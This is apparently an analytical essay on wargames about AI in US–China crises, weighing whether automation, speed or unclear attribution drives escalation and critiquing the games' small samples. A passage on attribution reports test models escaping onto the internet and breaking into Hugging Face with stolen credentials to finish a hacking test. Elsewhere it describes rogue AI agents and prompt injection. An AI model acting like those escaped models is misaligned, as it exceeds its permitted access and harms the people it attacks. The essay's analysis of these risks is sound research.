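In rounds two and three, players chose which part of Purple's military network to hit: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making or weapons. The informed players leaned towards processing and decision-making, and some wanted to disrupt the software that advised Purple's leaders so that people would have time to respond. They were wary of bombing data centres, which often stand beside power and telecommunications facilities, because civilian deaths could provoke Purple further. The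 uninformed players leaned towards weapons, since a strike on them would be quick, limited and visible. Only the uninformed group raised the danger that cutting Purple's communications might leave its algorithms working from old information and giving its leaders worse advice. The differences between the two groups' targets were too small to rule out chance.

Players also rated the danger of nuclear escalation on a scale from 1, no risk, to 6, a large-scale nuclear attack on civilians. In round two both groups expected Purple to retaliate with limited conventional strikes. In round three both saw a greater danger of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces. Knowing about Purple's AI made no significant difference to either rating.

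### The exception in round three

By the third round every player regarded Purple as hostile, and both groups believed the two states were at war. The informed players ordered limited strikes. They talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders, and wanted to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players struck harder, though still without nuclear weapons, and argued that Green should "escalate to de-escalate", meaning that a strong blow would persuade Purple to stop. The difference was statistically significant.

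CSIS concludes that ignorance about a rival's AI raises the risk of escalation only once fighting has begun. It recommends that American and Chinese officials discuss how automation affects escalation before a crisis over Taiwan. The result partly fits the view that people still decide, since people chose the stronger strikes without time pressure from a machine. But it counts against the claim that AI changes little, because the groups differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI, and the group that knew less used more force.

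Round one shows some evidence of the same tendency. Informed players chose the mildest signals, such as quiet diplomacy and intelligence gathering, ten times, compared with four times for uninformed players. Signals of intensity 3, the middle of the scale, made up 36 percent of the informed group's choices (14) and 60 percent of the uninformed group's (23). The researchers suggest that informed players trusted Purple's sensors to pick up a faint signal, while uninformed players used stronger ones to probe what Purple could do.

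### What 29 players can show

A finding of no significant difference has two possible explanations. The treatment may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The smallest difference that an experiment of this size would reliably detect is easy to estimate. Suppose players face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to recommend a strike, and that about half of them say yes. Then:

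smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 / 14.5) ≈ 0.52, or 52 percentage points

The 14.5 is the number of players in each group, half of 29. The 0.5 is the sum of the two groups' variances, each of which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when half the players say yes. Dividing 0.5 by 14.5 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.19, so random assignment would typically produce a gap of about 19 percentage points between the groups even if the treatment did nothing.

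The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. Adding 0.84 gives an experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the stated size.

The experiment could therefore reliably detect an effect only if knowledge of Purple's AI raised the share of players making a given choice from roughly a quarter to roughly three quarters. The formula is only approximate for groups this small, but a more exact one would lead to the same conclusion. The experiment would have missed a real effect of 25 points, which would matter a great deal to a president, about three times in four. The severity scales record more than a yes or no, but even there the two group averages would need to differ by about one standard deviation, which is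 a large effect in studies of behaviour. The null results make an enormous effect unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

The significant result in round three could be a false alarm or an exaggeration. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about one in four. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large gap can reach statistical significance. For a yes-or-no choice with 14 or 15 players in each group, the gap must be about 36 percentage points. Knowing less about Purple's AI may well lead to harder strikes, but the true effect is probably smaller than the one in the game.

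The signalling counts are even weaker evidence because they count choices rather than people. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, roughly what 13 players would make if each picked three. One player's choices are not independent, since a cautious person will probably pick three cautious options. Even if all 39 were independent, the smallest detectable difference would be about 32 percentage points, larger than the actual gaps of about 24 points for the middle signals and 15 for the mildest.

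The players in each room also talked to one another. One persuasive advocate of escalating to de-escalate could have swayed a whole room, and that person's influence would then look like an effect of the intelligence estimate. Because there were two rooms in each of two sessions, the 29 judgements may be closer to four independent observations than to 29.

CSIS acknowledges that it needs more players, including more from outside the United States, and that differences in age, gender or professional background may have affected the results. It also recommends testing several levels of AI, including none. Its main finding is that varying levels of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, but the game varied only what players knew about a rival's AI. In the script, Purple ordered every attack deliberately, nothing malfunctioned, and no weapon acted faster than its commanders. The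 results are therefore not direct evidence of how leaders respond to an AI accident.

Part of this view's conclusion was also built into the format. The researchers write that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, but their players had no algorithm to hand them to, and every round stopped so that people could decide.

### A test that could settle the dispute

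An experiment to settle the question would have to vary how much time machines leave for human judgement and let players choose how much to delegate to them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the right type of game, an analytic wargame, which researchers design like a scientific experiment and run many times to test a specific hypothesis. The Hoover game by Lamparth and colleagues came closest, and organisers could adapt its method.

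Teams would begin by setting the rules for their own automated defences, after learning at random that the rival had automated its defences or had kept people in charge. This would test whether leaders really do hold on to decisions when a competitor lets go of them. The organisers would then override the teams' settings, much as the president in the Hoover game used the weapon whatever the players advised, and assign each team at random to one of three versions of the same clash:

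1. Automated systems on both sides exchange fire, and the team hears of it only after ships are on fire.
2. The exchange unfolds one shot at a time, and the team must approve each of its own.
3. Human commanders fight over several days and cause the same losses as in the first version.

Comparing the first two versions would show how much damage a chance to intervene prevents. Comparing the first with the third would show whether leaders respond differently to sudden losses caused by machines than to equal losses caused slowly by people. If people still control events, most teams would probably refuse to delegate much to AI, and teams in the first version, once they regain control, would probably stop the fighting about as often as teams in the third. If speed is the main danger, teams would probably delegate more when the rival does, and those in the first version would more often end the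 exercise in a wider war. A mixed result is quite possible, with teams delegating freely and then working hard to calm things down.

The rival would also need to be able to back down. Purple escalated whatever Green did, so the CSIS game could show that players tried diplomacy but not whether it worked. A branching script would solve this without making every run different. For example, the rival would halt if the team held its fire for a set time and shoot back if it did not.

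The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Detecting a difference of 20 percentage points with the same reliability would take about 98 independent decisions per version, or roughly 300 in all. With teams of four or five, as in the Hoover game, the experiment would need about 1,300 people, six times as many as Hoover recruited. If each player decided alone, about 300 people would be enough, but there would be none of the discussion among advisers that, on this view, slows a crisis down.

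## The view that not knowing who or what acted is the main danger

Players in the CSIS experiment never had to ask who had fired Purple's missiles, but real governments may have to act without knowing who or what caused the harm. In *Aquatic Tiger*, the Chinese team struck bases on Taiwan in response to an attack on a frigate, though it had only guessed who the attacker was. Some researchers think a crisis involving AI is most dangerous when a government has suffered serious harm and does not know whether a rival, a criminal group or a runaway system caused it. The government feels pressure to respond at once, and the right response to one culprit may be the worst response to another.

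Investigators attribute a cyberattack by studying the attackers' methods, the networks they passed through and the motives of likely suspects, and these clues can conflict. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri describe a fictional attack on the American power grid. The attackers route it through American networks, which complicates the legal position of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. One private security firm blames the Russian government with high confidence, while another blames politically motivated hackers, possibly in Romania.

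A cyberattack may now also come from an AI system that nobody ordered to attack. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing a test of their hacking ability had found a way onto the internet. They used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, an online community for AI developers, in order to complete the test. A victim who saw only that stolen credentials had been used would probably have suspected a criminal or a foreign state. An attack can also be mistaken for a malfunction. In a prompt injection, an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions, and from outside the hijacked system may look faulty.

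### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND wrote its Robot Insurgency scenario to cover both AI-enabled attacks that a state might control and attacks that AI agents might carry out on their own. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with groups that differed a good deal in experience.

| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
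|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Principals are the most senior officials, and the analysts came from RAND and other research organisations. Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, so only the fourth run had the same kind of participants as a real government meeting. The organisers made small changes to the scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion.

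The first turn opened with the attack by hijacked machines that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks worldwide. The government was weighing both military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents. All four groups debated who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Response players favoured | China's role |
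|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Partner, needed at once |

Players considered these responses mutually exclusive, but the table suggests a narrower conflict, because a terrorist attack and a rogue AI would both call for working with China. The urgent question is therefore whether China carried out the attacks, which may be easier to answer than who did. For example, if the attacks had also damaged Chinese systems, China could offer to show the damage, although a government might sabotage some of its own equipment as cover.

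Misjudging who or what acted could do serious harm in either direction. If the United States moved forces towards Taiwan while AI agents were spreading, it would lose the Chinese help it needed to contain them. China, knowing that it had not attacked, would see the mobilisation as unprovoked and might respond in kind, causing inadvertent escalation. If China was guilty and the United States asked for its help, American officials might reveal weaknesses in their networks to China and give it time to act against Taiwan.

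American politicians have begun to make the case for cooperation in similar terms. In November 2026 Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). That shared interest helps only once both governments accept that rogue agents did the hacking.

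The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" responses:

- strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, including command and communications systems;
- isolate data centres that the attackers may have compromised;
- plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

These steps would still be difficult and expensive. All four groups doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines. Officials would need to know which machines were in use and which were most at risk, and would need cooperation from the companies, some of them foreign, that built and ran the machines. Some players thought off switches would have to be physical, since an attacker might control the software. Players also asked for estimates of the economic damage their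 emergency measures would do.

Not knowing the culprit behind an attack gave players a reason to wait, but uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming inclined them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Once the second briefing identified uncontrolled AI agents as the attackers, all four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China, and thought Washington should set up a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area.

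Even after the attacker was named, players had to guess the agents' goals, because the agents had no known motives and did not communicate. Players asked for ways to trace who had built or owned such agents and to tell whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. The table has no row for an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, which would be both a rogue AI and China's responsibility.

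The players said that doubt about the source mattered a great deal to their decisions. But the evidence is what they said they would do if they believed one thing or another. RAND did not give one group proof that China was responsible and a second group proof that a rogue AI was, and then compare their recommendations.

### When to act on a suspicion

A simple calculation shows how incompatible responses make a decision harder. Suppose a president must either mobilise against China or cooperate with it, and puts the probability that China launched the attack at p. Let M be the harm done by mobilising if China is innocent, and C the harm done by cooperating if China is guilty. The expected harm is (1 − p) × M from mobilising and p × C from cooperating. Mobilising is the better choice only when

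p > M / (M + C)

If mistaken mobilisation would do four times as much harm as mistaken cooperation, the president should be more than 80 percent sure that China is guilty before mobilising. If mistaken cooperation would do four times as much harm, anything above 20 percent is enough. Two advisers who agree on how likely Chinese guilt is can therefore recommend opposite responses because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

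The president can also wait for the investigators. Assuming that they will find the right answer, waiting is best as long as the harm it does, W, is smaller than the expected harm of the better guess:

W < the smaller of (1 − p) × M and p × C

Fear of a second attack raises W, which is why the players who feared one leaned towards acting. The no-regret steps lower W, because a well-defended power grid takes less damage while officials wait. Fast attribution also lowers W by shortening the wait. Doubt about the culprit is most dangerous when either mistake would be disastrous and waiting would also do serious harm. The Robot Insurgency scenario met all these conditions, but a real incident might not.

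### Whether RAND's script produced the finding

Smith and colleagues list attribution first among the seven issues on which players' decisions depended. The exercise's design made this emphasis very likely. The scenario did not identify the culprit, and the organisers invited players to consider attribution and listed choosing among possible culprits as one of the first turn's decisions. Players with that agenda would discuss attribution even if real leaders would care much more about something else.

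RAND's other scenarios support this objection, because in each one the discussion followed the uncertainty that the designers had written in. In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to respond to AGI. Shenk and colleagues ran the Viral Uplift scenario ten times with 119 participants. In it, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players argued about how much AI had changed biological threats, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

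Naming the attacker is also a design choice. In the game described in the Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017), the organisers told players who was behind every attack. They acknowledged that they had sacrificed realism to explore their main question. A game designed this way cannot show that attribution matters, and the design of Robot Insurgency made the opposite finding very unlikely.

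The time that RAND's players spent on attribution is therefore poor evidence of its importance. The conflict between their responses is better evidence, because it depends on the options a government has, not on the exercise's agenda. A navy cannot easily prepare to fight China near Taiwan while American and Chinese engineers work together to shut down infected networks. A scripted exercise cannot show how often a government would face this choice, or how long it would remain unsure who or what had acted.

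Smith and colleagues have suggested a better test. In future runs, RAND may let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly. If the organisers let only randomly chosen groups do this, while the others played the original version, they could see whether attribution changes the final recommendation or only the discussion.

### Exercises in which players knew the attacker

In the three European exercises by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, officials knew from the start that criminals were misusing the scenario's government-backed model, FlowGPT. In the second turn, a competitor's model appeared with equal abilities and few safety restrictions. Its weights were open, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government lost the influence it had held over FlowGPT's developer.

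Doubt about who was attacking did not change decisions, but Shamir and colleagues found that two other uncertainties slowed or weakened the response. The officials had no agreed threshold at which cyberattacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to judge what the model could do, so they had to rely on its developer's account, which might be biased.

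Knowing that criminals were responsible did not settle whom to act against, either. The officials could restrict access to FlowGPT, but their government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed. They also discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. RAND's American players had debated a similar question about China, but here it arose even though everyone knew who the attackers were.

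CSIS's exercise for members of Congress, on 21 July 2026, is closer to a great-power crisis. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, led members of the House homeland security committee and the select committee on China, who played the American government. The game examined what might happen if China obtained AI that could hack as well as Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026).

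The scenario began in summer 2027 with a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. American analysts suspected that Chinese hackers were targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* reports that players were unsure whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They also had to judge whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

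An AI agent named Red Kraken played Beijing. In each of three moves, the two sides distributed a limited number of tokens across ten targets. Five targets were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved newer weak points, such as stolen credentials, manipulated sensors and prompt injection. A side won the move if it had three more tokens than its opponent on a target.

The members first spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, causing disruptions of three to five days. In the second move, the members protected the main transport hubs. Red Kraken attacked ports again and added the commercial software and technology firms that connect shippers with terminals. In the third, it corrupted the data that AI-enabled logistics systems use to forecast demand and route cargo. The scoring rule favoured concentration, so some of the agent's success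 may come from the rule rather than insight into Chinese strategy.

Doubt about the source appears not to have affected these choices. The members were allocating defences, and a port needs protection from hackers whoever they are, so these were the kind of no-regret decisions RAND's players had looked for. The important uncertainty was about Beijing's intent. CSIS concluded that a short disruption could leave leaders trying to work out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking, and that China would gain from this delay. The members' own arguments about intent are not public because the organisers sent reporters out before play began.

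The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation mixed accident and hostile action more thoroughly than any of these. Participants played American agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later briefings added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI, so the same incident could have been a malfunction, sabotage or both.

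The Institute for Security and Technology reports that teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to agree on a proportionate response and a way to contain the system. One participant, Peter Huang, complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute's account includes no decisions or votes, so it cannot show whether doubt about the source changed what the teams did.

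### Whether doubt makes leaders rash or cautious

The attribution argument also has to show that not knowing the culprit leads governments to act recklessly, since it might instead make them hold back. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, examined the related question of whether uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emption or restraint, using a wargame with 580 players. The wargame was about cyber operations and nuclear weapons, not unknown attackers.

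Three CSIS games published in September 2025 come closest to a direct comparison. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the US Principals Committee after a deadly cyberattack by humans, not AI. Each game had a different suspect and a different level of certainty about who was responsible. At the end, the researchers asked every player whether the United States was at war.

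| Suspect | Attack | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker | Players who answered "yes, at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Power cuts in winter, as Russia renews its war in Ukraine | A few, indirect | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, during a quarantine of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

Harding and colleagues found that players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind the attack. In the Russia game, some players were willing to blame Moscow publicly and start retaliating before they were sure. Others wanted to wait, or to leave room to back down if the attackers turned out to be criminals. The group considered limited measures, such as targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa or sending more troops to Poland, and several players worried about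 starting a world war. In the Iran game, players moved quickly to military strikes.

The players with cyber expertise also pointed out that the United States had no counterattack ready and would need weeks to prepare one. The delay frustrated their colleagues but would give investigators time to work. Military forces already near Taiwan could act much sooner, so uncertainty about who or what acted might be more dangerous in RAND's scenario than in this one.

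The comparison is too weak to show that doubt causes caution. Iran was the weakest opponent and had killed the most people, and either fact could explain the harsher response, as Harding and colleagues acknowledge. There were also so few votes that, if the certainty of attribution made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between Russia and Iran would still arise by chance about three times in ten.

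Players in the CSIS exercises may also have known who was responsible. The published scenario texts name Russian military intelligence and the Chinese government as the attackers before listing the facts available to policymakers, so players who read the whole text were pretending not to know. RAND's design is better in this respect because its first briefing left the culprit open.

The CSIS researchers want to run 30 to 40 more games, varying the number of deaths, the strength of the opponent and the clarity of attribution. Suppose 20 groups received a clear attribution and 20 an unclear one, and each group made one yes-or-no decision about military force. By the formula used above for the CSIS experiment on AI, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points or more. That would be enough to test whether doubt usually stops leaders from using force,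 but they could easily miss a smaller effect.

The exercises also differed on whether intent mattered, which complicates the argument. RAND's players wanted to know whether an AI attack was accidental, apparently because the answer would affect their response. In the CSIS games, players did not ask about intent until the organisers raised it, and most then agreed that it did not matter. One player in the Iran game said, "We have to deal with results, so I care less about their intent." If a rival's AI system accidentally killed thousands of people, leaders who reasoned this way might retaliate even after investigators had explained what happened.

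The China game suggests that a confrontation can remove doubt about who was responsible for an attack, even without new evidence. American intelligence had only low confidence that a Chinese group had poisoned Chicago's water, and one player warned against responding before they knew more. Yet players asked less and less about who was responsible, apparently because China was also moving against Taiwan. The transcript contains the word "Taiwan" 50 times and "Chicago" 11 times. The Chinese team in *Aquatic Tiger* reached its conclusion about the frigate in much the same way, during its own quarantine of Taiwan. RAND set its scenario in roughly present-day politics, where players had less reason to settle on one suspect. If a runaway AI system caused the same damage during a Taiwan crisis, few people might still ask who or what had done it.

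## What teams do after an AI weapon kills by mistake

In the Hoover Institution's wargame about Taiwan, players know that their own side's weapon killed the Chinese militia members. They learn of the deaths afterwards and have time to plan the next seven days. The game therefore reveals little about how teams respond when they don't know who attacked, and it cannot show machines acting faster than their commanders can respond. It can show whether people keep decisions about force for themselves, and what they do after a machine on their side has killed people. The experiment, by Lamparth and colleagues, had 48 teams, which makes it the largest of the exercises with a staged AI accident.

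### The crisis and the weapon

The Hoover Institution's slide deck *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* gave players the background to a crisis that builds over several months of 2026. In April, an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters the zone in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May, the United States announces new missiles for Taiwan, which would make an invasion much less likely to succeed but would require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. In June, China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States sends a carrier strike group led by the USS Ronald Reagan.

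Chinese fighters then fly over the American ships and lock their missile systems onto them, while militia boats come close enough to risk collisions. When a destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the boats crowd it, and militia members shoot at a helicopter bringing extra guards. They hit nobody, and the American commander does not return fire. By this point his crews are overloaded, his officers struggle to interpret their rules of engagement, and the ships' existing defences react too slowly to so many boats and aircraft.

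The commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links the defensive weapons of every ship in the group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to engage first. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire on its own or wait for a person to approve each shot. According to the slides, full autonomy would increase combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent, because the system engages targets faster when it doesn't wait for approval.

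The players are deputies to cabinet officials, joined by the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, and they must recommend how to use the system. The president has given them three priorities, in this order:

1. Protect the lives of American service members.
2. Minimise damage to the carrier group's ships.
3. Avoid escalating the crisis with China.

The briefing encourages players to delegate to the AI. The overworked crews, the slow defences and the president's first two priorities all favour the fastest setting, and only the third priority favours caution. A team that insists on human approval accepts a weaker defence of American sailors, at least in theory, to reduce the risk of a mistake. If players still choose human approval, that is some evidence against the argument that competition and speed will push people out of the decision.

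### Who gets to fire

In the first move, teams could choose from seven orders and combine them. Three told the ships to hold fire unless the other side fired first, to hold fire unless the president approved, or to hold fire at all costs. One allowed the commander to fire at any Chinese vessel that came close. The other three let software choose targets and fire, let software choose targets while a person fired, or had a person do both.

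Organisers varied two features at random in this move, and both should have mattered to that choice. Some teams heard that the system had assessed threats correctly 95 to 99 percent of the time in tests, and others heard 70 to 85 percent. Some heard that the crew had trained on it under conditions much like the current ones, and others heard that only part of the crew had any hands-on practice.

If the system assessed 300 boats and aircraft over a few days, the more accurate version would get between 3 and 15 wrong, and the less accurate one between 45 and 90. Players did not learn what kinds of errors these would be. A single accuracy figure covers both overlooking an attacker, which threatens the president's first priority, and mistaking a fishing boat for an attacker, which threatens his third.

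Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, said in an undated interview with the institution that players generally did not trust the AI. About 300 people had played by then. She said nobody wanted crews to work without any help from software, but players preferred some human oversight of firing even if it made the defences less effective.

Her summary gives no numbers, and the published paper does not supply them. Lamparth and colleagues wrote it to compare people with language models, so they chart how much more or less often the models chose each order than the human teams did. Human teams chose fully automatic fire less often than one of the models, GPT-3.5, but the chart does not show how many human teams chose it.

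### After the deaths

The second move begins three days later, after hundreds of incidents. The president has set the AI system to fire automatically, and a destroyer connected to it shoots at militia boats, causing what the briefing calls "significant Chinese casualties". People in China treat the dead as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies say nothing while they wait to see what Washington will do.

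The teams then receive one of two accounts of China's behaviour, again at random.

| China's posture | What the teams hear |
|---|---|
| Escalating | In a secret speech, Xi Jinping has said that the time is ripe to take Taiwan. China declares the seas around the island its internal waters and starts to regulate all flights in and out. |
| Holding | China condemns American recklessness but calls for calm. It announces live-fire exercises, but American intelligence sees no new deployments, and the militia and coast guard boats have left the area around the carrier group. |

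Lamparth and colleagues found that China's posture affected what the teams did. They found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

The result for posture fits the view that people still decide and that AI changes little. Players responded to what the rival appeared to want, much as CSIS's players lost interest in who had poisoned Chicago's water once China was moving against Taiwan. But the two versions of China differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether teams were reacting to Xi's speech, to the claim over the sea and air, or to whether the boats had gone. Both versions also follow the same accident, so the experiment cannot rule out that teams facing an escalating China would have responded the same way if no weapon had misfired.

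As in the CSIS experiment, "no effect" may mean only that there were too few teams. If the researchers divided them evenly, 24 teams had the accurate weapon and 24 the less accurate one, and the same formula gives

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(0.5 / 24) ≈ 0.40, or 40 percentage points

Suppose 60 percent of all possible teams would demand human approval for the less accurate weapon and only 40 percent for the accurate one. That difference would matter to an admiral, but an experiment of this size would miss it about seven times in ten. The experiment would be equally limited in detecting an effect of crew training. For a combination of the two factors, such as an accurate weapon with a poorly trained crew, each group would have only about 12 teams, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 57 percentage points.

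In an earlier round of the research, with 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was not statistically significant. They don't report this tendency in the later version, which had 48 teams. A very large effect should have become clearer with more than twice as many teams, so the earlier tendency was probably due to chance or to a moderate effect that 48 teams are still too few to confirm.

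China's posture did have a statistically significant effect. With 24 teams in each group, a choice that about half the teams make has to differ by about 28 percentage points to reach significance, so the effect was probably large. It would be surprising if accuracy had mattered as much, since it changed one line of the briefing while posture changed the whole political situation.

### What 0.94 and 0.65 measure

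Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams behaved consistently from one move to the next. They classified each of the 21 options in the two moves as aggressive or de-escalatory.

| Move | De-escalatory options | Aggressive options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold fire unless fired upon; hold fire without the president's approval; hold fire at all costs | Fire at nearby Chinese vessels; software targets and fires; software targets and a person fires; a person targets and fires |
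| 2 | Diplomacy; economic incentives | Military action; deter or preserve the status quo; attack; defend; call up reserves or start a draft; raise defence production; economic punishment; special operations; information operations; foreign intelligence; domestic intelligence; cyber operations |

The probability of aggressive choices in the second move was 0.94 (uncertainty range 0.86 to 1.00) after aggressive choices in the first move, and 0.65 (0.50 to 0.78) after de-escalatory ones.

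The 0.65 is not reliable evidence that two thirds of the cautious teams turned hawkish after the weapon killed, because the second move offered a larger share of aggressive options. Four of the seven options in the first move count as aggressive, compared with 12 of the 14 in the second. A team choosing at random would pick an aggressive option 57 percent of the time in the first move and 86 percent in the second.

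Lamparth and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the two probabilities. If each of the 24 cautious teams had counted once, the margin around 0.65 would run from about 0.46 to 0.84, which is wider than the published one. The figures may therefore count single choices or let a team appear in both categories. If they count choices, 0.86 is the right comparison. In that case 0.94 is hard to distinguish from random choices, while 0.65 is clearly lower, which would mean that teams with a restrained first move stayed more restrained than one would expect from the menu alone.

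The labels are also debatable, and the researchers call them subjective and use them only to compare people with models. A team that decided to deter China, defend its own ships and gather more intelligence would have chosen three options labeled aggressive. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that American players nearly always open a game by hedging for time, with intelligence gathering, covert operations and perhaps a small cyber operation, which she calls "the throat-clearing move". The paper classifies all of these as aggressive. It also classifies as aggressive the first-move order that gives software the least authority, under which a person chooses the target and fires.

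The gap between 0.94 and 0.65 also can't measure the effect of the accident, because every team went through the accident and each team picked its own first move. A hawkish team would tend to score high in both rounds. The researchers expected this and read the numbers as a sign that teams are fairly consistent. The figures are evidence against the fear that a killing would push every team, however careful, into an equally aggressive response.

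### The session in which players took China's side

Hoover later ran the game from China's side, with American political staffers and China specialists playing Xi Jinping's advisers. Joshua Keating described this autumn 2025 session in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, 4 June 2026).

Keating's team approved the AI system but required a final order from a person before it fired. Every other group did the same, and none of them dropped the requirement as the crisis grew more dangerous. The script had the system fire anyway. American politicians then called for retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Trump was close to announcing a formal alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

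The strength of this unanimous result depends on how many groups there were, which *How AI could make wars go nuclear* does not mention. If there were four, they would all agree on human control about one time in four even if three groups in ten would normally choose full autonomy. Still, the session and Schneider's summary of some 300 players together make it fairly likely that most people who play this game want a person to approve each shot.

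The players could easily favor human control because no ship is lost to a slow operator in either version of the game. The only drawback they saw was a percentage on a slide. Keating's team, playing the leaders of the Central Military Commission, also kept the final order for itself. No commission in Beijing could approve shots one at a time against incoming missiles, so a real fleet would have had to give that authority to someone on board or lose the benefit of the system. The players did not have to deal with this problem.

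The script also leads to the same deaths whether a team is careful or reckless, so the game cannot show whether human control prevents accidents. In the American version, the president overrules any team that asked for human control. In the Chinese version, the machine fires despite its setting. Advisers who were overruled can still say they were right, whereas those whose machine fired anyway have reason to think the setting was worthless.

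Organisers have a good reason to give all teams the accident, even the cautious ones. If only reckless teams had accidents, few cautious teams would reach the second move in a crisis worth studying, and researchers would be comparing teams that differed in temperament as well as experience. But the organisers could have run the same three days without the killing for some teams. They did not, so there is no way to tell what the killing changed.

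The form for the second move lists 14 responses, from a military draft to cyber operations, but not switching off the AI system, apologising, paying compensation or inviting China to join an investigation. Teams could write these into their plans, and some may have done so. A tick-box for each would have let the researchers count them and reminded players under pressure that the options existed.

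### What officers and cadets say about trusting AI

Surveys of military officers can help check whether the caution of Hoover's players is peculiar to wargames. For *Trust but verify* (2024), Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The armed forces choose future generals and admirals from these students. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI-enabled weapons and equipment used in a war against a power nearly as strong as the United States, and rated their trust in each from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). Features such as precision, human supervision and purpose varied at random across the descriptions.

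Trust fell sharply when a system used lethal force without supervision. It rose when people supervised the system, when it gathered intelligence instead of killing, and when it rarely misidentified targets. One officer wanted more than 95 percent precision from any strike system for which no human could be held accountable. Hoover's more accurate weapon would just about have met that standard, and the less accurate one would have fallen far short.

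Precision therefore mattered to Lushenko's officers, while accuracy had no detectable effect on Hoover's teams. These results are compatible. Each officer rated nine systems, so Lushenko could compare answers from the same person, across more than 800 ratings, and detect much smaller effects than an experiment with 48 teams could. Rating a system is also easier than deciding what to do with it. A player can believe that a 99 percent accurate weapon is better than an 80 percent accurate one and still want a person to approve every shot from either.

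The survey also bears on the argument about competitive pressure. Lushenko told some of the officers that China or Russia was adopting similar technology, and weak oversight still reduced their trust. But a survey cannot reproduce the pressure of a fleet under fire, and officers' attitudes do not decide what a navy buys or how it sets its weapons.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets training to become officers at American universities. They trusted AI-enabled systems more than the officers did, and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. The cadets would be operating ships' defences in the 2030s, when the war college students would be commanding fleets.

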